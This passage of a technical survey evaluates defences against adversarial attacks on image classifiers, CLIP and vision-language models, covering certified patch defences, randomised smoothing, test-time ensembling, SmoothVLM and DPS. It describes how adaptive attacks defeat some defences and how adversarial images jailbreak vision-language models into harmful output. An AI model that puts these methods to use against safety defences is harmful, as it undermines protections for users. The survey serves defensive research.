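Results on ImageNet may not carry over to other kinds of image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With two networks trained in the ordinary way, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. It also reduced accuracy on images with a real adversarial patch, from 76.1% to 72.8% for one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% for the other, because the networks misread the masked signs.

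Training on masked signs raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points respectively. PatchCleanser's proof applies to any classifier, but the method certifies few images unless the classifier has learned to classify masked images correctly.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate against small changes to the whole image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to every pixel value, classify many noisy copies and return the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If p₁ is the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up, no perturbation with a Euclidean size below R can change the result:

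R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

The proof works by finding the classifier that would be easiest to attack, given these probabilities. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. A perturbation of size d moves the cloud of noisy copies straight towards that boundary, and the probability of the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This probability stays above one half as long as d is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), which is the radius the formula gives for two classes. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about the classifier.

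A larger radius requires either more noise or a vote closer to unanimity. To certify a radius of 1 with σ = 0.25, the classifier must give the same answer on 99.997% of noisy copies, assuming that all the others go to one rival. With σ = 0.5, 97.7% is enough. But more noise also hides more of the picture, as the ImageNet results show:

| Radius | Best noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
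|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small for images of this size. In a 224×224 photograph, the common limit of 8/255 per value allows a perturbation with a Euclidean size of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table.

Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so the defender must estimate the probabilities from a sample. The certificate then holds with high probability instead of certainty, and allowing for sampling error makes it smaller. Band voting avoids both drawbacks because the defender can classify every band. When Levine and Feizi sampled bands at random on CIFAR-10 and estimated the vote, certified accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 57.4% for the exact count.

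Newer versions remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this for a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Repeating the noise removal five times and taking a vote raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The paper attributes the gain to images that the classifier usually gets right, because voting makes the right answer more likely for them.

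### Why neither certificate covers the other attack

The certificate for noisy copies covers only perturbations up to a certain Euclidean size, which a patch can far exceed. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives a size of 1.7. Three such pixels give 3.0, the largest radius in the table. A 32×32-pixel patch contains 3,072 values and can have a size of up to 55.

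The patch certificates cover pixel changes of any size, but only within a patch. A faint perturbation over the whole image touches all 224 bands, so the attacker could in principle change every vote, and no lead is large enough to certify the prediction. PatchCleanser has the same weakness because no mask covers the whole perturbation.

Levine and Feizi tested band voting on CIFAR-10 against a faint perturbation of this kind, made with the iterated fast gradient sign method. The vote was somewhat less accurate under this attack than an undefended network.

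## Crops and flips at test time, from robustly trained classifiers to CLIP

Adversarial training gives a network some resistance to faint perturbations of the whole image, which the patch certificates do not cover. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) asked whether averaging over a few crops and flips, which needs no retraining, could add to that resistance.

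### A few fixed views on a robust network

On CIFAR-10, test-time transformation ensembling works as follows:

1. Keep the original image and make a mirror image of it.
2. Add a border of zeros, four pixels wide, and cut a 32×32 square out of the result. This shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction.
3. Repeat this for up to four positions and mirror each crop as well.
4. Run all the views through the network and average the class scores.

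Pérez and colleagues chose the crop positions at random once, then used the same positions for every image. They kept the positions fixed so that an attacker could compute exact gradients through the whole system. They then ran AutoAttack against the averaged output, not just the network.

| Network | Limit | Clean, alone | Clean, with views | Attacked, alone | Attacked, with views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
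| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 85.14% | 53.11% | 55.49% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust network tested | 8/255 | 89.48% | 89.41% | 63.29% | 64.55% |
| CIFAR-100, most robust network tested | 8/255 | 60.38% | 60.39% | 29.15% | 30.01% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 16/255 | 65.32% | 65.87% | 4.23% | 6.44% |

Across seven robust networks on CIFAR-10, the views raised robust accuracy by 2.04 points on average. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points in either direction. On CIFAR-100, the average gain in robust accuracy was 1.29 points.

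The gains are small, but the usual checks don't suggest that they come from the attack getting stuck. On a smaller TRADES network, the views added 2.2 points against a five-step attack and 2.7 points against a 100-step one, so extra steps did not erase the benefit. With a perturbation limit of 64/255, accuracy fell to 0.01%, as expected when a working attack is allowed such large changes.

Most of the benefit came from the mirror image. Adding it alone raised the TRADES network's robust accuracy by 1.70 points, while adding only crops raised it by at most 0.52. The best combination used eight views, which raised accuracy by 2.38 points but required eight times the computation.

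### Why the clean images survive

The crops keep at least 28×28 of the original 32×32 pixels, or 77% of the picture. On ImageNet, Pérez and colleagues cut 224×224 crops from a 256×256 image, which also keeps 77%. Guo cropped to 16% of the picture and then enlarged the crop.

The networks had also trained on the same flips and shifted crops. To see how much this mattered, Pérez and colleagues added blurred copies, which the TRADES network had not trained on. Its clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to between 76.78% and 81.59%, depending on the blur, and its robust accuracy fell by three to seven points. A four-pixel shift, too, is harmless only to a network trained on such shifts. When they trained a TRADES network without shifted crops, adding these crops at test time cut its clean accuracy from 82.40% to as low as 77.03% and its robust accuracy from 48.64% to as low as 41.39%.

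In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained a larger gain by averaging inside the network. They shift the image by a few pixels in every direction, run each version through most of the network, realign the resulting feature maps and average them. Shifts of up to three pixels give 49 versions.

They tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacking it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Accuracy under attack rose from 48.22% to 56.08% when the attacker did not know about the shifts. It rose to 53.58% when the attacker could use the gradients of every shifted version, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 85.02% to 84.93%.

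### The same views on CLIP

To classify an image, CLIP compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog". It converts the image and each caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

Standard CLIP is not adversarially trained, and adding this training afterwards takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, compared three adversarially trained versions with the original on 13 datasets. Their clean accuracy was 36% to 47%, compared with 62.57% for the original, and their robust accuracy stayed below 10%. This is one reason researchers have looked for defences that don't require retraining CLIP.

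Two such defences appear in most comparisons. Test-time counterattack, or TTC, adds a second perturbation that moves the image's embedding as far as possible from its position after the attack. It does this only if slight random noise hardly changes the embedding, because attacked images can be unusually stable under such noise. Robust test-time prompt tuning, or R-TPT, makes many views of the image and adjusts the numerical form of the captions until the views give confident answers. It then combines the answers, giving more weight to views whose embeddings are close to those of other views.

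Su and Balogh tested these methods, along with plain crop-and-flip averaging and their own defence, ATAC, on the 13 datasets. They attacked with ten steps of projected gradient descent, with a limit of 4/255, and did not adapt the attack to the defences.

| Defence | Clean | Attacked | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.57% | 0.11% | 3.6 |
| Crop-and-flip averaging | 62.96% | 8.63% | – |
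| TTC | 58.65% | 19.74% | 20.7 |
| R-TPT, 64 views | 60.37% | 33.05% | 916.3 |
| ATAC | 60.20% | 80.94% | 18.4 |

Crop-and-flip averaging again does not lower accuracy on clean images, but it recovers few attacked ones, even when the attacker does not expect it. Averaging reached 35.40% when the perturbation limit was 1/255. The larger perturbation probably pushes CLIP so far towards a wrong caption that most of the cropped and flipped views still produce a wrong answer, and averaging them can't correct it.

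### How ATAC corrects an embedding

ATAC uses the views to estimate which way the attack moved the image's embedding, and then moves it back:

1. Make five views: a mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in both directions.
2. Compute the embeddings of the original and the five views.
3. For each view, work out the shift from the original's embedding to the view's, and average the five shifts.
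4. Measure how well the shifts agree, using the average cosine similarity between each shift and the mean shift.
5. If this score exceeds 0.85, add seven times the mean shift to the original embedding. Otherwise leave the embedding alone.
6. Compare the result with the captions as usual.

(The paper's formulas define the shift in the opposite direction, which would move the embedding away from the views. This is probably a sign error, because the stated aim is to undo the attack.)

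Rotating a clean image moves its embedding a little, in a direction that depends on the rotation. Rotating an attacked image also disrupts the perturbation, so all five embeddings tend to move back in a similar direction. If the shifts are equally long and every pair has a cosine similarity of c, the agreement score is √(c + (1 − c)/5). Five unrelated shifts would score 0.45, and a score of 0.85 requires a pairwise similarity of about 0.65.

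This works only if the views disrupt the perturbation. In a smaller test on five datasets, the standard views gave 76.6% robust accuracy, while five random colour changes gave 2.7%. Random colour changes also did little to protect Xie's networks in 2017.

### Correcting only the suspicious images

The step of seven times the mean shift takes the embedding far beyond those of the views, which could ruin the embedding of a clean image. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes how, in test-time defences of CLIP generally, changes that help with attacked images can distort the embeddings of clean ones. The 0.85 threshold is meant to prevent this. It works like a detector's threshold, except that flagged images are corrected instead of rejected.

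With a threshold of 0.7 or less, ATAC corrected so many clean images that clean accuracy was extremely low. With a higher threshold, it corrects fewer clean images but also fewer attacked ones. At 0.85, clean accuracy fell by an average of 2.37 points. Images that ATAC does not correct keep CLIP's original answer, so it must still have corrected at least 2.37% of clean images on average.

Clean accuracy fell by nearly six points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.6 points on photographs of cars. It rose by 1.2 points on Country211, where the task is to tell which of 211 countries a photograph comes from.

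### Robust accuracy above clean accuracy

ATAC classified 80.94% of attacked images correctly but only 60.20% of clean ones, which is a warning sign that the attack was weak. An attacker is always allowed to leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

The gap was widest on datasets where CLIP is weak. On Country211, ATAC correctly classified 16.45% of clean photographs and 65.55% of attacked ones. The original photographs did not become more informative about the country when they were attacked, so the additional information must have come from the perturbation.

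Su and Balogh explain that an ordinary untargeted attack uses the correct label to push the image's embedding away from the correct caption, so the direction of the push reveals the label. ATAC estimates that direction and moves the embedding the opposite way. The embedding can end up closer to the correct caption than the clean image's embedding was.

They tested this explanation on six datasets by changing how much the attack depended on the label. Clean accuracy with ATAC on these datasets averages about 58%.

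| Attack | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit 4/255 | 81.4% |
| Ordinary, limit 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| Stopped at the first wrong answer | 54.1% |
| Moves the embedding without using a label | 37.5% |
| Targeted at a wrong class | 35.4% |

Stopping the attack early leaves the image closer to the original but makes the attack much more effective against ATAC. The smaller push produces less consistent shifts, so the defence has less to reverse. A targeted attack, which pushes the image towards a wrong caption instead of away from the correct one, cuts accuracy to less than half of that in the ordinary test. Su and Balogh say that robust accuracy no longer exceeds clean accuracy in these harder tests, which is true on average but not on DTD, a collection of textures, where accuracy was 49.7% under the early-stopped attack and 38.5% on clean images.

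The second row of the table is the clearest evidence that the ordinary attack is inadequate. A limit of 127.5/255 lets an attacker turn every pixel the same mid-grey, which leaves nothing to recognise, so successful perturbations certainly exist. The attack missed them on nearly nine images out of ten. The same problem appeared with Carlini-Wagner attacks, where ATAC's accuracy rose from 55.3% at a limit of 1/255 to 78.6% at 4/255. Accuracy should never rise with the limit, because a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

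### An attacker who knows about ATAC

*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) notes that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed specifically against them. Su and Balogh designed two such attacks on ATAC. Both replace its on-off threshold with a steep but smooth curve, so the attacker can compute a gradient through it.

The "avoid" attack tries to fool CLIP while keeping the shifts scattered, so that ATAC makes no correction. The "lure" attack does the reverse. It makes the shifts agree, which triggers the correction, and looks for a perturbation that makes the corrected embedding match a wrong caption. With a limit of 4/255 on six datasets, the "avoid" attack reduced average accuracy from 76.67% to 24.25%, and the "lure" attack reduced it to 7.21%. (The paper's figures for the individual datasets give slightly different averages: 79.7% before, and 24.6% and 7.7% after.)

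The "avoid" attack is probably weaker because its two aims conflict. Pushing the embedding away from the correct caption tends to make the shifts agree, which the attacker is trying to prevent.

Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining accuracy "nontrivial", and TTC did worse, falling from 16.46% to 1.28% under an attack designed for it. They also count it in ATAC's favour that attacking it takes over four times as long as attacking TTC, though that is still only about 0.65 seconds per image. Both attacks on ATAC used only ten steps. An attacker who used more, or kept the more damaging of the two results for each image, would probably lower ATAC's accuracy further.

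On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, most of the gain from Lao's extra views remained under an informed attack. That network already classified about half of the attacked images correctly without the extra views. Undefended CLIP classifies almost none correctly at 4/255, so nearly all of ATAC's robust accuracy depends on a correction that the attacker can anticipate.

### Other views and corrections in 2026

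Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, looked for the kind of view that most reliably moves an attacked image's embedding towards the correct caption. Random perspective distortion, which makes a picture look as if seen from an angle, did best. AGC averages the embeddings of several distorted views and moves the original embedding towards that average or beyond it. It moves the embedding further when the views' embeddings are similar to one another but differ from the original.

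On eight datasets, with perturbations limited to 4/255, AGC had a clean accuracy of 56.7%, compared with 57.4% without a defence, and a robust accuracy of 82.9%. Plain averaging over views had a clean accuracy of 55.9% and a robust accuracy of 40.0%. Like ATAC, AGC was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which is a warning sign. On satellite photographs, it classified 30.0% of clean images and 93.4% of attacked ones correctly, so the attacker, whatever they knew, would have caused far more errors by leaving the photographs unchanged.

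*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of its correction from image to image, because a defender does not know how strong an attack is, and a correction large enough for a strong attack goes too far on a clean or weakly attacked image. It adds weak and then strong noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves each time. The relative increase in movement from weak to strong noise tends to be larger for attacked images, so the defence uses it to set the strength of the correction.

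The increase does not separate clean images well from weakly attacked ones, so ReACT-CLIP also compares CLIP's class probabilities before and after a slight spatial change to the image. It corrects the embedding only if the two measurements together exceed a threshold. On 12 datasets, robust accuracy stayed at about 60% for every limit from 1/255 to 16/255. The attacker did not take the defence into account, and the flat result is a reason for caution, because raising the limit 16-fold would normally help an attacker considerably.

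Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, identify suspicious images without making extra views. They edit one layer of CLIP so that it reacts strongly to the kind of internal change that attacks produce and only weakly to clean images. If the reaction exceeds a fixed threshold, the defence alters the image slightly, moving its representation first away from its current state and then towards those of clean images. Average robust accuracy on 16 datasets rose from 1.0% to 52.3%, with little effect on clean accuracy. The perturbation limit was only 1/255, and the attack as they define it targets CLIP without the edit.

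Two other papers from 2026 report results against attackers who knew the defence. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) extends TTC to more than one view. Its defence, MAC, computes a counterattack for the original image and another for one randomly altered copy. It then scales each counterattack by how much a further alteration changes the embedding, so that clean images receive little correction, and averages the results.

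On ten datasets, MAC's clean accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 58.9% for undefended CLIP. Its robust accuracy was 45.2% against a 100-step attack with a limit of 4/255, computed on CLIP alone, and fell to 17.5% when the attacker computed gradients through the defence. R-TPT's accuracy under the second attack was 36.2%, but that attack was designed for MAC, so the result doesn't show that R-TPT is the stronger defence.

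Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, studied whether combining views in a better way would help. Their defence, SAFER, protects a ResNet-18 classifier that keeps adjusting itself to the images it receives. It makes four random views besides the original, discards the one whose internal features agree least with the others, and weights the rest by how well they agree. Accuracy on clean images typically fell by one or two points on two of the three datasets, but by several points on parts of the third.

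Combining the views this way worked better than a plain average against perturbations computed on a substitute network. With every image attacked, accuracy across four kinds of picture was 79.8%, compared with 76.8% for the plain average. The advantage disappeared when Koziak and Guo attacked the defence itself, using expectation over transformation on a set of paintings. Accuracy fell from 80–84% to 13–18% when the attacker drew one random set of views per step, and to 6–7% with eight sets. The plain average fell just as far, so they attribute the weakness to the random views rather than the rule for combining them.

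## Majority voting and partial images in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer in free text rather than with a classifier's fixed labels, so a voting defence needs a rule for which answers count as the same. The JailGuard detector needs such a rule too.

### A vote over masked copies

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose one such rule in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*. Their defence, SmoothVLM, is meant to counter adversarial patches that make a model write what the attacker wants. They made patch versions of two earlier attacks that had altered the whole image slightly. One adjusts the patch until the model's internal representation of the picture resembles that of a different picture, such as one of a bomb. The other adjusts it until the model is likely to produce sentences from a collection of harmful text.

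They first took 300 images that had fooled LLaVA-1.5 and disturbed part of each patch. Turning random pixels black worked better than swapping their colour channels or giving them random colours, and cut the attack success rate from 100% to about 5%. The defender does not know where the patch is, however, so SmoothVLM masks pixels all over the picture:

1. Make up to ten copies and turn a random share of the pixels in each black, for example 20%.
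2. Get the model's answer for each copy.
3. Have a second language model mark each answer as matching the attacker's target text or not.
4. Take the majority of these marks.
5. Return a random answer from the winning side.

Unlike a crop, this kind of masking affects every part of the picture about equally. At a masking rate of 20%, nearly every copy has between 16% and 24% of a 32×32-pixel patch masked. If masking 15% of the patch is enough to disable it, the patch will fail in almost every copy. If it takes 30%, almost no copy will have enough of the patch masked, and voting cannot make up for a masking rate that is too low.

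Sun and colleagues calculate the chance of a successful defence with the binomial formula from the first section. For one fixed image the formula is appropriate, because the defender draws each mask independently. If 80% of masked copies defeat the attack, at least five out of ten do so with a probability of 99.4%. (This counts a five-five tie as a success. If a tie counts as a failure, as in the paper's printed algorithm, the figure is 96.7%.)

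They call the defence "certifiable", but the 80% in this example would have to come from experiments or assumptions. The formula assumes that masking disables the patch, and that masking the rest of the image does little to weaken that effect. A patch designed to survive masking would violate the first assumption. The patch certificates described earlier are much stronger because they hold for any patch of the stated size.

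### How to count free-text answers

SmoothVLM gives each answer one of only two marks, so the vote decides whether an attack is present, not which answer is best. On a clean image, every answer should get the mark "no match", and the system then returns one of them at random. Clean accuracy should therefore be about the same as with a single masked copy, even though the defence runs the model ten times.

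The second language model must also be given the answer the attacker wants. Sun and colleagues supply this target text in their experiments, but a real defender would not have it. A general check for harmful content could work instead against some attacks, but it would not detect an answer that is wrong but harmless.

Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *SmoothGuard* by grouping the answers by meaning. They add random noise to nine copies of the image and leave a tenth copy unaltered. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, and a standard clustering method divides the embeddings into two groups. The defence returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group. This needs no knowledge of the target, but it assumes that the attack fails on most of the copies.

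Su and colleagues tested it with an adversarial image that makes models comply with harmful requests. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the attack success rate fell from 41.4% to 23.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-VL. On POPE, a test of whether models claim to see objects that are not there, they report slightly better scores on clean images for Qwen and slightly worse ones for LLaVA. Scores for conversation and image description hardly changed.

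Grouping by meaning probably works less well for questions with a precise answer. "The total is 47" and "The total is 41" differ by one character, and their embeddings may be almost identical, so a correct and an incorrect answer could be grouped together. Questions about whether an object is present would not reveal this weakness.

### SmoothVLM's own tests

With ten copies, SmoothVLM reduced the success rate of both patch attacks to 5% or less on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Every attack had succeeded without the defence, because Sun and colleagues kept only patches that worked.

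They also tried an attacker who knows about the masking and uses expectation over transformation. After 8,000 steps, the attack had not reached the required loss, and its success rate stayed very low. They suggest such attacks are harder on vision-language models than on classifiers. LLaVA represents a picture as 576 tokens, and the patch has to bring them all close to those of the target picture, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to change one answer.

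This is better evidence than a test with an unaware attacker, but a stronger attack might still succeed, as one did against BaRT. Sun and colleagues considered averaging over masks intractable for the attack that uses harmful text, because the basic attack already takes half an hour. But Gao's experiments with classifiers suggest that one random mask per step might be enough. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to faint perturbations of the whole image.

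The tests provide little evidence about clean images. Sun and colleagues report "context recovery" of 67.3% to 95.0%, but this measures how often the defended answer for an attacked image matched the model's answer for the original, not accuracy on unattacked images. Defeating an attack also didn't always restore the original answer. With few copies and only 5% of pixels masked, many answers matched neither the attacker's target nor the original answer.

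### Using crops as hints

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the clean cost of voting in *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision* ("LVLM" stands for large vision-language model). They argue that altered copies are too incomplete to vote on the final answer, but can still provide useful hints. Their defence is called DPS:

1. Make three crops: a half-size one from the centre, a random one of between a quarter and half the image's size, and an "adaptive" one. For the adaptive crop, GPT-4o-Mini finds any text in the picture, and the crop keeps the rest.
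2. Ask the model to describe each crop and answer the user's question from it.
3. Summarise the three responses and put them into a new prompt, together with the question and the full image.
4. Return the model's answer to this prompt.

In one example, a model is asked whether a cat is a Somali or an Abyssinian. The cat is an Abyssinian, but an attacker has added text to the picture calling it a Somali, and the model repeats this. Two of the crops lead to the answer "Abyssinian". The third shows only fur and leads to no firm answer. Given all three summaries and the full picture, the model changes its answer to "Abyssinian".

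The method depends on the model's answers being more stable for clean images than for attacked ones. Zhou and colleagues define confidence by how little the answer varies when they add different prefixes to the question. In their example, the model answered correctly about a clean picture despite a misleading hint, and again when the question offered only two wrong options. In an attacked version, noise made the model report a horse, and the hint "There is a bird" then made it describe a bird. Warnings that the image might be under attack did not help, but a correct hint did.

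These are individual examples, so they illustrate the claim without showing how often it holds. Zhou and colleagues also give a formula, in which the probability of an answer T after the hint is proportional to

P(T | image) · φ(T, hint)

where φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer agrees with the hint. The table applies the formula to four made-up cases with one right and one wrong answer, ignoring all others. The hint has a φ of 0.9 with the answer it supports and 0.1 with the other.

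| Image | Right answer, before | Wrong answer, before | Hint supports | Right answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.15 | 0.80 | Right answer | 63% |
| Clean, easy question | 0.95 | 0.03 | Wrong answer | 78% |
| Clean, hard question | 0.60 | 0.30 | Wrong answer | 18% |
| Strongly attacked | 0.01 | 0.98 | Right answer | 8% |

The first two rows show the behaviour that DPS relies on. In the third, the model had less confidence in a correct answer, and the bad hint overturned it. In the fourth, the attack was too strong for a good hint to correct the answer. Zhou and colleagues state that the right answer always ends up more likely than the wrong one under attack, but their formula implies this only if the hint favours the right answer by a larger factor than the attack favours the wrong one. A stronger attack could therefore defeat DPS even when the crops produce correct descriptions,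 much as a higher margin let Carlini-Wagner attacks get past feature squeezing.

### Attack success with DPS

The experiments tested three commercial models, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini and Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, on six datasets. Three of the datasets contain images that mislead the model about what they show, and the other three contain images meant to make it produce harmful content. For the harmful-content datasets, the DPS prompt also asks the model to avoid harmful topics, and a variant of DPS adds a language model that rewrites harmful answers. The table gives average attack success rates.

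| Aim of the attack | Model | Vote over ten noisy copies | One random crop | DPS | DPS with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Qwen-VL-Plus | 91% | 48% | 31% | – |
| Wrong answer | GPT-4o-Mini | 76% | 51% | 39% | – |
| Wrong answer | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 88% | 60% | 39% | – |
| Harmful content | Qwen-VL-Plus | 67% | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Harmful content | GPT-4o-Mini | 57% | 9% | 5% | 4% |
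| Harmful content | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 32% | 14% | 8% | 5% |

A single random crop accounts for most of the improvement against misleading images, and DPS lowers the attack success rate by a further 12 to 21 points. Much of the protection against harmful content comes from the safety instructions. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models these instructions without any crops, the attack success rates were 38% for Qwen-VL-Plus, 6% for GPT-4o-Mini and 12% for Gemini. Adding the crops lowered these rates by 11, 1 and 4 points respectively.

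Voting on its own did very little. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues took four other defences that leave the image unchanged, ran each one seven times per image, and took a majority vote. On the dataset that includes the cat, voting lowered the attack's success rate against each defence by only five points, for example from 75% to 70%. Repeated answers to the same attacked image mostly share the same error, so voting helps only if the copies of the image are changed in ways that disrupt the attack.

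Other image transformations also helped less than DPS. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, attacks from two misleading datasets succeeded 53% to 87% of the time with four of Guo's transformations from 2017, 33% to 35% with a method that removes perturbations using a diffusion model, and 25% to 30% with DPS.

### The clean cost on MM-Vet

Zhou and colleagues measured performance on clean images with MM-Vet (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a test of 218 questions about 200 images. Most of the questions require several skills at once. GPT-4 compares each free-text answer with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 1. The final score is the average, expressed as a percentage.

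The vote over noisy copies lowered the score from 69.3 to 52.4 for GPT-4o-Mini, from 68.8 to 53.1 for Gemini-1.5-Flash and from 57.3 to 47.3 for Qwen-VL-Plus. DPS with rewriting scored 66.8, 67.8 and 54.8 on the same three models, in that order. The next table shows these changes by skill. The last two columns are averages over the three models.

| Skill | Vote, Qwen | Vote, GPT-4o-Mini | Vote, Gemini | Vote, average | DPS, average |
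|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | −6.8 | −13.0 | −13.2 | −11.0 | −2.5 |
| Reading text | −14.5 | −22.3 | −20.4 | −19.1 | −1.8 |
| Knowledge | −4.0 | −21.5 | −16.8 | −14.1 | −2.4 |
| Writing | −1.8 | −23.3 | −15.9 | −13.7 | −2.9 |
| Spatial awareness | −13.1 | −18.1 | −23.0 | −18.1 | −2.9 |
| Arithmetic | −26.9 | −27.3 | −24.2 | −26.1 | +0.4 |
| Total | −10.0 | −16.9 | −15.7 | −14.2 | −2.0 |

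The rewriting step may cause some of the small drop in score with DPS. MLLM-Protector, a defence that only checks and rewrites harmful answers, lowered GPT-4o-Mini's score by 2.3 points, almost as much as the 2.5 points with DPS. The largest loss in a single skill was 9.9 points, for Qwen-VL-Plus in spatial awareness. Crops may be especially misleading for this skill, because an object on the left of the picture can end up on the right of a crop.

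DPS also sends the model fewer queries than the vote, an average of five per image, or six with rewriting, compared with ten. On the pet pictures, DPS with rewriting took about 72 seconds per image, but on one of the harmful-content datasets it took 218. Zhou and colleagues give an average of 232 seconds for the vote and about 9 for MLLM-Protector.

### Why reading and arithmetic suffer

A person or a model can recognise a dog from its outline, fur, ears or surroundings, and noise seldom hides all of these. A printed digit has only a few thin strokes, and losing one can turn an 8 into a 3. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4V Turbo, without any defence, with its image-detail setting on high and on low. The low setting reduced the score for reading from 75.9 to 59.2, for spatial awareness from 76.8 to 58.4 and for arithmetic from 69.5 to 46.2. The recognition score fell only from 62.9 to 61.3,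 and the scores for knowledge and writing rose slightly.

Losing detail therefore hurts the same three skills whose scores fell most, on average, under majority voting. Arithmetic is hurt most because every arithmetic question in MM-Vet also requires reading, and one misread digit usually makes the answer wrong. If a model reads each digit correctly 95% of the time and a sum contains six digits, it reads all six correctly only about 74% of the time, assuming independent errors.

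GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini also dropped 16 to 23 points in knowledge and writing, which lost detail doesn't fully explain. Heavy noise may have prevented these models from recognising what the question was about. Zhou and colleagues do not report the score for a single noisy copy, so we can't tell how much the noise lowered the scores or whether the vote recovered any of the loss.

The arithmetic scores tend to move in steps of about 3.8 points, which implies that only 26 questions test arithmetic. The average loss of 26.1 points is therefore about seven questions per model, and Gemini's improvement of 3.9 points with DPS is about one question.

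Zhou and colleagues describe one question that Gemini got right only with DPS. The picture redefines the "×" sign, and the solver has to work out the rule from four examples. None of the crops helped. The adaptive crop was completely black, presumably because the picture contained only text, and another showed only "3 × 2 = ?". The model rejected all three suggestions, went back to the full picture and found the rule. The improvement came from a second attempt at the problem, and a prompt to check the answer might also have produced one.

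### Noisy copies compared with crops

The MM-Vet results do not isolate the effect of voting, because the two defences differ both in how they alter the image and in how they use the answers. The baseline that Zhou and colleagues call SmoothVLM adds random noise to ten copies, while DPS uses crops. The results include neither a vote over crops nor a single crop, so a vote over crops might lower the score by more or less than the 14 points measured for noisy copies. The arithmetic example suggests that crops would also do badly on questions about text, because they cut equations apart.

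The noise also puts the vote at a disadvantage under attack. Sun and colleagues found masking more effective than replacing pixels with random colours, at least against patches. More importantly, most of the attacks in the comparison contain readable words, which noise tends to leave legible.

Zhou and colleagues also kept only attacked images that had already fooled the model, so the attack success rate without the defence is 100% by design. As in Kou's tests on classifiers, the results measure only how many errors the defence corrects.

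Selecting images in this way can also make a defence look better than it is, because some attacks may fail if the experimenter repeats the question. Results for MLLM-Protector give a rough estimate of this effect, since it only checks for harmful content and cannot correct a cat's breed. On the three commercial models, 94% to 100% of the misleading attacks still succeeded with it, so chance had little effect. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, only 65% to 73% did, so some of the improvement attributed to DPS on that model probably did not come from the crops.

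The cat question offers two breeds, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. If the other questions in that dataset also offer two choices, the attack success rates of 44% to 57% with a single random crop are close to what guessing would give. DPS did clearly better than guessing on Qwen-VL-Plus, with an attack success rate of 30%, but not on Gemini, at 49%.

### Words as attacks

Only one of the six datasets uses a perturbation computed from a model's gradients. In four of the others, the attack consists at least partly of words in the picture. One of these four has handwritten labels with the wrong name next to an object, and another has a misleading sentence at the top of a pet photograph. The other two of these four combine generated pictures with written requests for harmful content.

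A crop can completely remove words written on an image. A half-size crop from the centre leaves out a strip along the top, where the pet dataset puts its sentence, and the adaptive crop is designed to remove text. In the 2017 tests, cropping worked for a different reason. The perturbation remained in the crop but no longer lined up with the network's weights.

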